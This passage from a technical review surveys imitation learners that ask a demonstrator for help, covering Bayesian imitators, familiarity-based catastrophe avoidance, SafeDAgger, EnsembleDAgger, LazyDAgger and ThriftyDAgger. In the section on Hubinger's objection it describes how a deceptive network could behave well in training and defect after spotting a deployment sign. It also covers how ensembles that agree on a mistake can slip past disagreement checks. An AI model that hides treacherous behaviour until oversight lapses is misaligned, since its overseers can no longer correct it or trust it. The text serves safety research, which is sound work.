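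Cohen and colleagues don't analyse models that are only approximately right. They consider it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either. Their argument for Theorem 2 can be extended to test this idea. Suppose one candidate gives every action a probability within a factor of 1.001 of the representative's, whatever the history. While this candidate is in the top set, the imitator's probability of taking any given action unaided is at most 1.001 times her probability of taking it.

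However, the approximate model may later drop out. On average, the inverse of the true model's weight never rises, but the inverse of the approximate model's weight can rise by a factor of up to 1.001 with each answer. After 1,000 answers, the upper bound on the chance that the approximate model has dropped out is therefore 2.7 times α/w, where w is now that model's prior weight. After 10,000 answers, the bound is about 22,000 times α/w. The designers can compensate by lowering α, but the imitator then asks more often, so the mismatch can build up over more answers.

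The calculation also requires the candidate to be close in every situation. A model that matches the representative on 99.9% of emails but assigns zero probability to what she does with deletion requests isn't within any finite factor of her policy.

### Models that leave some questions open

In the comments on the forum post, Vanessa Kosoy suggested infra-Bayesianism as a way to avoid needing an exact model. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can make definite predictions about some things and leave others open. Kosoy expected that such a hypothesis would model only the parts of reality that the available computing power could handle.

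For example, a hypothesis might give only a range, such as a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the representative grants a discount. That is true of the representative who grants half of all requests, though it isn't exact. If the imitator applied its minimum rule to this range, it would grant a request with probability 0.4, refuse with probability 0.4 and ask with probability 0.2. It would never drift to granting 80% of requests. But it would ask about one request in five forever, because the hypothesis never becomes more precise. To make queries rare, the imitator would also need narrower hypotheses and some way to tell when it could trust them.

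Paul Christiano was "fairly uncertain" that infra-Bayesianism would solve the problem. Kosoy was more optimistic, but she said some details still needed work and she couldn't yet fully specify the right prior. She thought specifying it would be most of the work of building artificial general intelligence. Nobody in the discussion stated a theorem about this kind of imitator.

### Judging by familiarity

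The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* needs no prior. It decides when to ask by measuring how much a situation differs from those its mentor has already dealt with.

On each step, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then chooses the action. Each action's payoff is the chance that the step passes without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. For example, if an agent sends 10,000 emails and each has a 99.99% chance of doing no irreparable harm, the chance that none of them does is only 37%.

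Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. A learner can meet that standard and still make 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, any of which might ruin the company. The paper therefore requires the total regret to go to zero as the run length T increases. A longer run gives the agent more chances to fail, but the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start.

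The agent never observes the payoffs, because people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Its behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the payoffs, and the guarantee covers every set of payoffs that satisfies the paper's assumptions. But the guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor. The paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

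The assumption of local generalization has an exact form. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in another situation, x′, then

|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff in x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. Copying an answer from a nearby situation is therefore almost as safe as asking. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a description that treated size as one ordinary number would violate the assumption. A better description would place the two spots far apart.

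The agent doesn't need to know L or how the description works, but it must be able to find the distance to the nearest earlier case. In the privacy law example, a good distance measure would place a deletion request far from everything the representative has answered, so the agent would ask. But if the measure depended mainly on wording, the request could be close to an ordinary support question. The agent might then send the form, with no useful limit on the harm.

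### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization limits the harm of a single mistake, but small risks can add up. Theorem 4.1 in *Avoiding Catastrophe* shows that if an agent's number of queries grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T increases, whoever the mentor is. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

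In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the other is safe at the edges but becomes slightly risky towards the middle. A coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by querying in one. Both actions have the same payoff at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

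Suppose the agent takes a million steps and makes 100 queries. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. The agent has no information about at least 9,900 of the sections, so it chooses wrongly on about 495,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

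The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. With a million sections, one for every step, a wrong action would have at most a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent could choose wrongly every time and still have about a 61% chance of avoiding one.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1 for the conservative Bayesian imitator. If its candidates were all the possible mentors with 10,000 sections, and α were low enough, it would ask once in every section and never make a mistake. But that takes up to 10,000 queries, and more if there are more sections. Theorem 4.1 is about agents with one query limit that holds for all mentors. The imitator's limit depends on the true model's prior weight, which shrinks as the number of possible mentors grows.

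### Policies that an agent can learn

To rule out such cases, *Avoiding Catastrophe* also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too varied. Two standard measures of variety are the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no decisions. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing each situation in turn, even though some policy in the class fits all the answers.

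If the representative pays every refund up to a fixed limit, the VC dimension is 1. Any single request could be paid or refused, depending on the limit, but no limit leads to refusing a smaller refund and paying a larger one. If the limit is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 999, the Littlestone dimension is 9, because an opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range. If the limit can be any real number, the opponent can do this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, while the VC dimension is still 1.

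A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the paper's guarantee, whatever situations come up. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be somewhat random. An opponent may choose the distribution of the next situation, but cannot make any set of situations more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. When σ is 1, every situation is equally likely, and when σ is close to 0, the opponent has almost full control.

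The class of all computer programs has infinite dimension by both measures, since every finite pattern of decisions has some program that fits it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the broad list that Cohen and colleagues allow. The mentor must also take the same action whenever the situation is the same, because each policy gives exactly one action for each situation. The situation may include any part of the history, but a representative who grants half of all discounts at random still doesn't meet this requirement.

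### How the algorithm works

The agent starts by giving each policy in the class an equal weight. If the class is infinite, it uses a finite selection that approximates it. On each step, it asks the mentor with the same small probability, whatever the situation. When it asks, it lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently from the mentor. This is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning from a sequence of decisions.

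When the agent doesn't make such a random query, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the action that policy selects. It then searches its stored answers for the situation closest to the current one where the mentor took that action. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores her answer. Otherwise it takes the action.

Suppose the distance threshold is $10 and a client requests a refund of $640. The agent draws a policy with a limit of $700, which recommends paying. The closest stored request that the representative paid was for $610, which is $30 away, so the agent asks, and she refuses. Next, someone requests $612. The agent draws the same policy, finds the $610 payment $2 away, and pays without asking. If the representative's limit is $611, this is a mistake, but local generalization limits the harm because the two requests are so close.

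Random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the threshold limits the harm from each mistake to L times the threshold distance. Random queries also check some predictions on which the models agree, which the conservative imitator never does. An agent that asks about one step in a hundred at random would discover the mistake with the deletion requests after about a hundred of them on average, even if its distance measure had missed it.

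If the mentor's policy isn't in the class, the proof no longer limits the number of mistakes. The limit on the harm from a single mistake still holds, because it depends only on the mentor's real answers and on local generalization. But if the best policy in the class disagrees with her on 1% of steps, the agent may keep making mistakes at about that rate, and even small risks would add up over a long run. Still, a missing policy does less damage here than in the conservative imitator, where nothing limits the harm from an action on which all the models wrongly agree.

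### From one algorithm to a general method

Plaut and colleagues show that the check for unfamiliar situations can be added to any learning algorithm that makes few mistakes when it sees the right answer after every step. The agent asks on about k randomly chosen steps out of T and trains the algorithm only on those answers. If the algorithm would make at most R mistakes when shown every answer, its expected number of mistakes is now at most R × T/k. As before, the agent also asks whenever the algorithm's recommendation has no stored precedent nearby.

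For the refund limit in whole dollars, R is 9. In a million requests, with about 100,000 random queries, the agent makes at most 90 mistakes on average. Suppose L is 1 when distances are measured in thousands of dollars, so an error of $1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic. With a threshold of $1, the 90 mistakes add at most 9 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The check for unfamiliar requests adds on the order of a few thousand queries.

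In this simple case, the enumeration algorithm is far better, because it asks at most 999 times and never makes a mistake. The new method is useful when the requests are random enough and the agent can't list the policies, for instance because the limit can be any real number.

How fast the agent improves depends on n, the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, the total regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For the general method, the exponents are −1/(2n+2) and (2n+1)/(2n+2). The general method's agent therefore asks less often on long runs, but its regret falls slightly more slowly. The table shows how many times longer a run must be to cut each quantity to a tenth, ignoring constants and logarithms.

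| Dimensions | Regret, first algorithm | Query rate, first algorithm | Regret and query rate, general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² | 10²² |

A refund has one relevant dimension, the amount, but an email may need hundreds. The conservative imitator's bound on the query rate falls to a tenth when the run is a thousand times longer, however complicated the situations are. Its problem is the enormous constant s, whereas the guarantee here is weak because of its exponent. Both bounds describe the worst case, so either agent may need far fewer queries in practice.

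The computation is also demanding. For a class with VC dimension d, the first algorithm may need as many as (41/ε)^d policies to approximate the class to within ε. With d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is about 10⁴⁶ policies, each with its own weight. The paper leaves open whether a faster algorithm exists.

### Safety and success together

An agent that avoids every catastrophe might still accomplish nothing. *Avoiding Catastrophe* ends by asking whether an agent with only one attempt, in a world with irreversible actions, can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while its query rate goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, under the same kinds of assumptions. They believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many states.

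The agent and the mentor start in the same state, and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to, so an agent that ends up in "Hell" no longer counts as perfect.

The proof needs no change to the algorithm. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on which payoffs are used to judge it. The payoffs in the proof can therefore represent the probabilities of reaching certain states. An agent that is safe for all such payoffs must reach those states about as often as the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues divide the lost reward into a part from reaching different states and a part from taking different actions.

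Total regret now grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run, but the average regret per step goes to zero. A vanishing average is the natural goal for reward because rewards accumulate over the run, whereas the earlier guarantee required the total chance of catastrophe to vanish.

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that used outside help to guarantee reward in such worlds, by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019). Both assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Kosoy's agent is also Bayesian and chooses among finitely many hypotheses. With these added assumptions, it can eventually do as well as the best possible policy if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

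### When the world does restart

Learning from few answers is easier when episodes restart, because the learner can practise and its mistakes don't last. Cohen and colleagues compare two results for episodes of T steps. Syed and Schapire's (2010) method needs on the order of T³/ε labels to bring the learner's error rate below ε. Judah and colleagues' (2014) method lets the learner decide when to ask and needs on the order of T log(T³/ε). For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is roughly 1,800 labels instead of 100 million, before constant factors. But it requires the demonstrator's policy to belong to a known class with finite VC dimension, and the demonstrator to be close to deterministic in the value her policy achieves.

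Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, study a learner whose class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy. They start from Ross and colleagues' bound for DAgger, uTε, with the error rate split into two parts. The learner's extra cost is then at most

u × T × (e + r)

where u is, as before, the most that one wrong action can cost. The number e is the lowest rate at which any single policy in the class disagrees with the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the learner visits during training. The number r is the learner's average regret compared with that policy. With enough training, r can go to zero, but e stays. For 100 steps, u = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound never falls below 2, however many questions the learner asks.

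Ross and colleagues' result needs an algorithm that makes r small. Li and Zhang provide one for any policy class with a finite number of actions. It trains several policies on the demonstrator's answers, mixed with random examples from a distribution that covers every situation the policies might reach. It also needs a subroutine that finds the policy with the fewest errors on a set of examples. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning. A simpler variant, which doesn't need the covering distribution, was also competitive.

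The sales company would struggle to supply such a distribution, for the same reason it would struggle to simulate its clients. Li and Zhang also distinguish their goal from that of methods that keep a learner safe during training. Their bound applies to the learner's final policy, so the learner may make serious mistakes before training ends.

Li and Zhang describe another approach, by Sekhari and colleagues (2023), that reduces imitation to online regression, in which a learner repeatedly predicts a number and then sees the right value. This approach still assumes that a known class of functions contains the true one, but that function only has to give the demonstrator's average answer in each situation.

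The table compares the main guarantees. T is the length of one episode in the rows for worlds that restart, and the length of the whole run in the other rows.

| Approach | What must be true of the demonstrator | Does the world restart? | What is bounded | How queries grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian imitator | Policy is on a countable list | No | Probability of any event that is unlikely under the demonstrator, if the setting is fair | At most as T^(2/3), with a huge constant |
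| Catastrophe avoidance by familiarity | Deterministic policy in a learnable class, with local generalization | No | Total added chance of catastrophe, which goes to zero | Roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| General method for irreversible worlds | Same as above | No | Average lost reward, which goes to zero | Roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Judah and colleagues | Nearly deterministic policy in a class with finite VC dimension | Yes | Error rate in an episode | As T log(T³/ε) |
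| Imitation outside the policy class | Policy need not be in the class | Yes | Extra cost, down to a minimum set by the best policy in the class | A batch of questions in each training round |

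## Does asking on disagreement work with neural networks and real people?

The conservative Bayesian imitator compares a ranked list of candidate models at every step, but training a neural network usually produces just one. Gradient descent gradually adjusts the many numbers that determine the network's output to reduce the error on the training data, without calculating how plausible other models are. With only this one model, the imitator's top set would have a single member, so θ would always be 0 and the imitator would never ask.

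### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", raised this gap in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first wrote that the algorithm assumed the whole problem away, because he thought it required the trained network itself to be a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models. Some of those models may be treacherous, and the algorithm limits what they can do. Hubinger agreed that he had misread the setup and withdrew the comment.

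Hubinger still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent is a local search, so each network it tries is a small change from the one before. He expects developers to prefer local search however much computing power they have, because it is much more efficient than keeping track of every candidate. But it finds only the most easily reached model that fits the data. This is roughly like a Bayesian following only the model with the most posterior weight, which is safe only if that model isn't treacherous. Hubinger thought it would be very difficult to get the top N models out of such a search.

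Michael Cohen replied that a generally intelligent predictor would have to consider any model a human could think of, since scientists work by comparing hypotheses. Hubinger answered that gradient descent doesn't need to do science itself if it can find a network that does. In that case, the comparison happens inside the trained network, and the designers have no list of models to apply the minimum rule to.

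Vanessa Kosoy thought Hubinger's first comment was unfair, because treacherous models are a problem even for a perfect Bayesian, and the lack of a good mathematical theory of neural networks is a separate problem. She also expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning in some sense. Hubinger accepted this, but said this doesn't mean gradient descent has the error bounds that make the imitator safe. Cohen agreed that neural networks have no such bounds.

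### Substitutes for the ranked list

Kosoy suggested several ways to apply the idea to neural networks anyway. Designers could train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting points, and check how well its members agree. They could also use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best guess and a variance for every situation, with a larger variance far from the training data. Very wide neural networks behave much like Gaussian processes, so designers could use the matching process to measure a network's confidence. Or they could take a prediction, train another network to predict the opposite, and compare how long the two networks take to train. If the opposite is almost as easy to learn, the data probably don't determine which is right.

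Another of her proposals is to train a network to decide for itself when to ask. The network practises in a large number of artificial environments, where the designers know the true probability q of each outcome. It can ask, which earns 0, or it can give a probability p for each outcome, which earns

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε) over all outcomes

where δ and ε are small numbers that the designers choose. Suppose δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.001. A perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the network predicts a refund with probability 0.8 when the true figure is 0.7, it earns about −0.03, so it should have asked. If it gives a probability of 0.01 to an insult that the demonstrator would never write, it earns −8.9. Like Theorem 4, this reward punishes the network most for things that the demonstrator would never do. Kosoy said that the formula was probably not quite right.

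Hubinger objected that a network trained on this reward is not guaranteed to pursue it. A deceptive network could behave well in training and wait for a sign that training is over, such as the current year or news that someone has factored a famously large number. Kosoy replied that a purely artificial environment contains no such signs, and that if the real world resembles a random draw from the same environments, the network can't tell training from use. Hubinger conceded that the difficulty then lies in that assumption, but he seriously doubted that it would hold in practice. He also doubted that a network trained only on artificial data could compete with others.

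### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

By Theorem 2, the demonstrator's true policy probably stays in the top set, so if all the other models are wrong, it still disagrees with them. An ensemble, however, might not contain any network close to the true policy. And when the demonstrator answers a query, engineers add her answer to the training data and retrain all the networks, rather than eliminating the ones that were wrong.

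Suppose five networks steer a car, each by giving a number from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The demonstrator would choose 0.5, but the networks give 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. Their average squared error is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = (average output − right answer)² + variance of the outputs

Here the sum is 0.16 + 0.0002. The ensemble can measure only the variance, 0.0002, without knowing the right answer, so it gives almost no warning of a large mistake.

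Hubinger said there was strong evidence that networks trained in the same way behave alike, and that the variance between them will probably keep shrinking as networks get larger. That's harmless when they agree on the right answer, but if they share a mistake, a larger ensemble of larger networks may give even less warning of it. The panel of language models described earlier shared such mistakes on the GPQA test.

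Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, worried that networks trained in similar ways would have "correlated weirdnesses", partly because they favour the same kinds of solutions. He would still feel safer with an ensemble than with a single network, but thought it would only make the inner alignment problem less severe. Cohen agreed that the errors may be correlated and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

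Even when the networks disagree, deciding when to ask by their variance is less cautious than using the minimum rule. If four networks steer at 0 and one steers at 1, the variance is 0.16. If 99 steer at 0 and one steers at 1, it is about 0.01. A single network that disagrees with the rest therefore has less effect in a larger ensemble, even if it is the only one that is right. Under the minimum rule, a single model in the top set can trigger a query however many models it disagrees with.

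### Predicting the imitator's own mistakes

Several years before Cohen and colleagues published their algorithm, roboticists were building imitators that decide when to ask the demonstrator. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, a variant of DAgger. One network drives, and instead of comparing models, SafeDAgger uses a smaller network to predict whether the first network's steering will differ from the demonstrator's by more than a fixed amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the demonstrator takes over, and only those situations go into the next round of training.

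To train the smaller network, Zhang and Cho compared the driving network's steering with the demonstrator's and labelled a difference of more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, as unsafe. About 78% of the training examples counted as safe at first. The comparison ignored braking.

They tested the method in a car racing simulator. The demonstrator was a program that knew the positions and distances of other cars, while the driving network saw only camera images. After training on recordings alone, the network drove badly by itself. When the smaller network could hand control to the demonstrator, the car drove perfectly for up to three laps on each of three unfamiliar tracks. The demonstrator drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the network drove perfectly on its own. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly, although it trained on the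 same number of randomly chosen examples.

However, the smaller network gets its input from one of the driving network's own layers. If the driving network has learned to ignore something on the road, the smaller network may not be able to detect it either. The smaller network also learns from past mistakes, so it may not recognise a new kind of mistake.

### Asking when an ensemble disagrees

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a check on disagreement between networks. The imitator may act only if the variance of the ensemble's outputs is below a threshold and their average is close enough to the demonstrator's action. The second check requires the demonstrator to choose an action at every step during training, even when the imitator's action is used. An imitator working alone could use only the variance check.

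Menda and colleagues first checked whether an ensemble can imitate a Gaussian process. They fitted a wavy curve to eight points with an exact Gaussian process, two kinds of ensemble with ten networks each, and a single network with dropout, which makes repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. By eye, the ensembles' results looked most like the exact process's. But Menda and colleagues had rescaled each method's uncertainty to the same total, so the test shows where an ensemble's uncertainty is high, but not whether it is high enough.

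They then trained ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum. The pendulum's situation depends only on its angle and speed, so they could map every situation in which each check would let the imitator act. They adjusted the thresholds so that both checks allowed the same number of situations. The variance check mostly allowed situations close to the training data. The comparison with the demonstrator also allowed scattered regions, often dangerous ones, where the imitator and demonstrator agreed by chance.

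In a harder test, five networks learned to control a simulated running robot, with a trained program as the demonstrator. Menda and colleagues measured how well the imitator ran alone and how well it ran together with the demonstrator during training. For the same joint performance, the variance check produced better imitators than the comparison did. Using both checks always gave better joint performance than using either alone. Adding the comparison to the variance check blocks only one more group of actions, those on which the networks agree but which differ a lot from the demonstrator's, so some of those confident actions were probably mistakes.

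These experiments support the fairly modest claim that ensembles tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. Menda and colleagues use familiarity as a stand-in for safety, but note that this fails at "bottlenecks", where even an expert has to pass close to danger to reach the goal. If the training data cover such a situation well, the networks may agree even though a small error would be disastrous.

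They also assume that the demonstrator mostly does one thing in each situation. Suppose she passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Networks trained to minimise squared error, as theirs were, would all learn to steer straight at the obstacle, and the variance between their outputs would be close to zero. The conservative imitator can represent both choices, so it would pass on either side with the same probabilities as she does.

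### Fewer and longer interruptions

A robot that asks only when necessary can still exhaust its demonstrator if control keeps passing back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure her total burden as

burden = L × number of switches + number of actions she takes

where L is the time a switch costs her, measured in actions. If she helps ten times for two actions each, there are 20 switches, and her burden is 20L + 20. If she helps twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. When L is 30, because she has to stop her own work and walk over to the robot, that's 620 in the first case and 140 in the second.

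LazyDAgger therefore uses two thresholds. The robot hands over control when it predicts a large error, as in SafeDAgger, but takes it back only when its own proposed actions have come much closer to the demonstrator's. It can measure this second difference directly instead of predicting it, because the demonstrator is acting at the time. The method also adds random noise to her actions so that she faces more situations and the robot learns how she corrects them.

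In three simulated movement tasks, with a trained program as the demonstrator, LazyDAgger made 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. It needed 88% fewer demonstrator actions than DAgger and performed about as well. On a real robot handling fabric, it again made 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, and its success rate was 60% higher.

Longer interventions can require more actions from the demonstrator, as they did in a simulated fabric task. They still reduce the demonstrator's total burden when L, the burden of one switch measured in actions, is greater than the number of extra actions divided by the number of switches saved. For example, if LazyDAgger requires 100 more actions but 50 fewer switches, it reduces the burden when L is greater than two.

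### A budget for asking

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) combined ensemble disagreement with an estimate of risk. They argue that neither unfamiliarity nor a predicted difference between the robot's and the demonstrator's actions shows how much precision a situation requires. A gripper can deviate a lot without harm while moving through empty space, but not when it is about to grasp something. Their robot therefore asks the demonstrator for help when its ensemble's variance is high or when another network estimates that it is unlikely to complete the task.

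This risk estimate comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. To train the estimate, the designers have to provide a signal that indicates whether the robot has reached the goal. The conservative imitator needs no such signal, and neither do SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger. In all four robot methods, the policy that chooses the robot's actions still learns by imitation, even when the demonstrator is a program trained by reinforcement learning.

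The designers also set a budget, such as asking for help on 1% of steps. The robot sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations it has visited so far exceed it. Either test can trigger a request, so together they could select up to 2% of those situations. A run of unusual situations could push the rate higher.

With the conservative imitator, designers choose a level of caution, and the number of queries depends on how much the models disagree. With ThriftyDAgger, designers choose how often the robot asks, and the level of caution depends on that choice. If new situations resemble the old ones, a skilled robot keeps asking about the most unusual 1% of them, while a poor one may act alone in many situations it hasn't learned to handle. A predictable number of interruptions is useful for a person with limited time, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will ask whenever it should.

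With a human still available to help, ThriftyDAgger succeeded every time at inserting a peg in simulation and at routing a cable with a real robot. These results are for the robot and its helper together, so they don't show how well the robot would do alone.

### Where the methods stand now

Researchers still use these methods and compare new ones with them. The survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) gives ThriftyDAgger as its example of robots that request help. The survey separates three choices: who may start an intervention, when it happens and how much weight the new data get. Other researchers have changed how the robot estimates its uncertainty. *ASkDAgger* (2025) cites one such method, Diff-DAgger, which uses a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random actions and gradually removes the noise from them.

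*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives a driving simulator example in which an ensemble doesn't ask for help when the car is about to violate a safety rule, because the variance stays below the threshold. At another point, it asks for help although the car is driving correctly. The example motivates a new method and doesn't show how often such failures happen. But it confirms that networks can agree just before a serious mistake, which is the case that matters most for safety. Lowering the threshold might catch the violation, but it would also cause more unnecessary requests.

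*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares its own robot with EnsembleDAgger and other methods. When a person takes control of the paper's robot, it keeps computing what it would have done and records how that differs from the person's action. It then trains one network to predict when a person would intervene and another to predict the correction. Later, if the first network predicts an intervention, the robot adds the predicted correction to its own action and carries on.

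This saves the person's time, but the robot now uses a prediction of her answer instead of her actual answer. If both networks are wrong, nobody corrects the robot at that moment.

Cohen and colleagues see SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and LazyDAgger as evidence that choosing when to ask can save labels while limiting losses. They point out that all these experiments used environments that restart. A simulated car that leaves the track goes back to the start, so the experiments can't show whether a robot would ask in time to prevent its first irreversible mistake.

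### What asking demands of a person

Most of the demonstrators in these experiments were programs, which answer instantly and never get tired. Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people. Each participant supervised three simulated robots that inserted pegs, while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved performance on the participants' own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. The participants also switched between tasks less often and had less mental load and frustration. A study of ten people is enough to show that the timing of requests matters, but not how people would cope with rare, urgent requests after months of supervising robots.

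In a method called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever she thinks it needs help, rather than waiting for a request. She has to watch all the time, which is impractical with many robots. She also has to guess how the robot will behave next to decide when to take over and when to give control back.

If the robot does the asking, its request may come too late. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while control switches between it and a person. A robot folding fabric can pause, and a client can often wait an hour for an email, but a car on a motorway can't stop while its driver puts down her phone. The simulated car in the SafeDAgger test took 30 actions per second, so it would take 60 before a driver who needed two seconds to react could respond. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicts errors one second in advance and found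 a similar decline in the need for help, but one second is short notice for someone who hasn't been watching.

The conservative imitator's rule would be especially unsuitable for driving because it makes a new random draw on every step. If θ stayed at 0.2, control would switch between the imitator and the demonstrator about ten times per second. Designers could treat a longer stretch of driving as a single action, but the models would then have to agree on the whole stretch, the same difficulty as with whole emails.

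Even a demonstrator who responds in time may not understand the robot's situation well enough to help. Hoque and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent switches between robot and human control make this harder. Labelling without taking control is also difficult, because, as Zhang and Cho note, people drive poorly when they can't feel the effects of their steering. They add that ordinary DAgger quickly exhausts the demonstrator because it requires constant labelling.

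The table shows which assumptions of the theory these practical problems break, and which of the theorems about the conservative imitator no longer apply.

| In practice | Broken assumption | Results lost |
|---|---|---|
| An ensemble replaces the list of models | The true policy is a candidate with a positive weight | All five theorems |
| A budget prevents some queries | The imitator asks with all the missing probability | Theorems 3, 4 and 5 |
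| The situation gets worse during the wait | The environment responds in the same way whoever acts | Theorems 4 and 5 |
| The demonstrator is tired from answering, or confused by a sudden handover | Her choices don't depend on who acted before | Theorems 4 and 5 |
| The robot adds noise to her action | The action she chooses takes effect | Theorems 4 and 5 |

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* considered what happens if nobody answers the queries, using the earlier example where the imitator's models agree on an action that kills the demonstrator. If the system records each unanswered query as a decision to do nothing, the imitator eventually drops every model that predicts anything else. It then imitates a dead demonstrator, which is correct by the theory's standard. A milder version of this problem could occur when a sales representative goes on holiday and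 the system treats her silence as a choice, so the imitator learns that she ignores her clients.

The demonstrator may also be present but not know what to do. Imitators tend to ask in unusual situations, which may be unusual for her as well. The robot's own mistakes can also lead to situations that she would never have got into herself, where people find it hard to judge the right action. The conservative imitator should cause fewer of these, since when it acts without asking, it does only what she might have done. But unfamiliar situations can still arise that it did nothing to cause. If the representative has never seen a request to delete a client's records, she may guess, and the imitator will treat her guess as evidence of how to handle the next such request.

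## Can such an imitator support a system that outperforms its demonstrator?

An imitator that learns perfectly will handle a deletion request exactly as well as the sales representative does, wrong guesses included. The guarantees rule out anything much better, because under the (1 + θ) inequality no action can be more than 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator. This limit applies to brilliant emails as well as disastrous ones. Cohen and colleagues write that there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. The program will therefore never find the argument that wins a government contract if the representative would never find it.

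A reader of the forum post announcing the algorithm saw the imitator's inability to outperform its demonstrator as a serious weakness. The reader argued that if any other method can produce superhuman AI, pure imitation will lose out to it, and developers will have a strong incentive to switch. Michael Cohen agreed completely, and replied that intelligent action consists of prediction and planning, and that his algorithm deals only with prediction. An ideal planner uses the predictor's estimates to compare all possible plans and picks the best, so he thought treacherous behaviour could come only from the predictions. A cautious imitator might therefore be useful as one part of a more capable system.

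### Many imitators working together

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of an imitator, each working on a small part of it. A new imitator then learns to imitate the person and her helpers as a team, and its copies become the helpers in the next round. No copy has to be smarter than the person or team it imitates, because a group can do things that none of its members could do alone, as a company does.

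But small errors in the copies can compound. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano considered a tree of N simulated people who pass parts of a question to one another. Suppose each copy met the unproved guarantee mentioned earlier, so that it was at most 1 + ε times as likely as the real person to cause a catastrophe. With 1,000 copies, these factors could multiply to about 21,000 if ε = 0.01, but only to about 2.7 if ε = 0.001. Christiano therefore thought that ε might have to be as small as 1/N, and Cohen doubted that a larger ε would be enough. If the number of queries grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, a tree of 1,000 copies would need at least on the order of 1,000 queries, which is worthwhile only if people use the tree often.

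Successive rounds add another problem, because each new imitator learns from a team that already contains imperfect imitators. Cohen thought the bounds for each round could be chained, but conceded that they "would definitely grow". For example, if each of ten rounds has at most a 1% chance of losing the true model from the top set, the chance of losing it in at least one round is at most 10%. Answering a query also takes more work, since the demonstrator is now a person with a team of helpers, who may have queries of their own.

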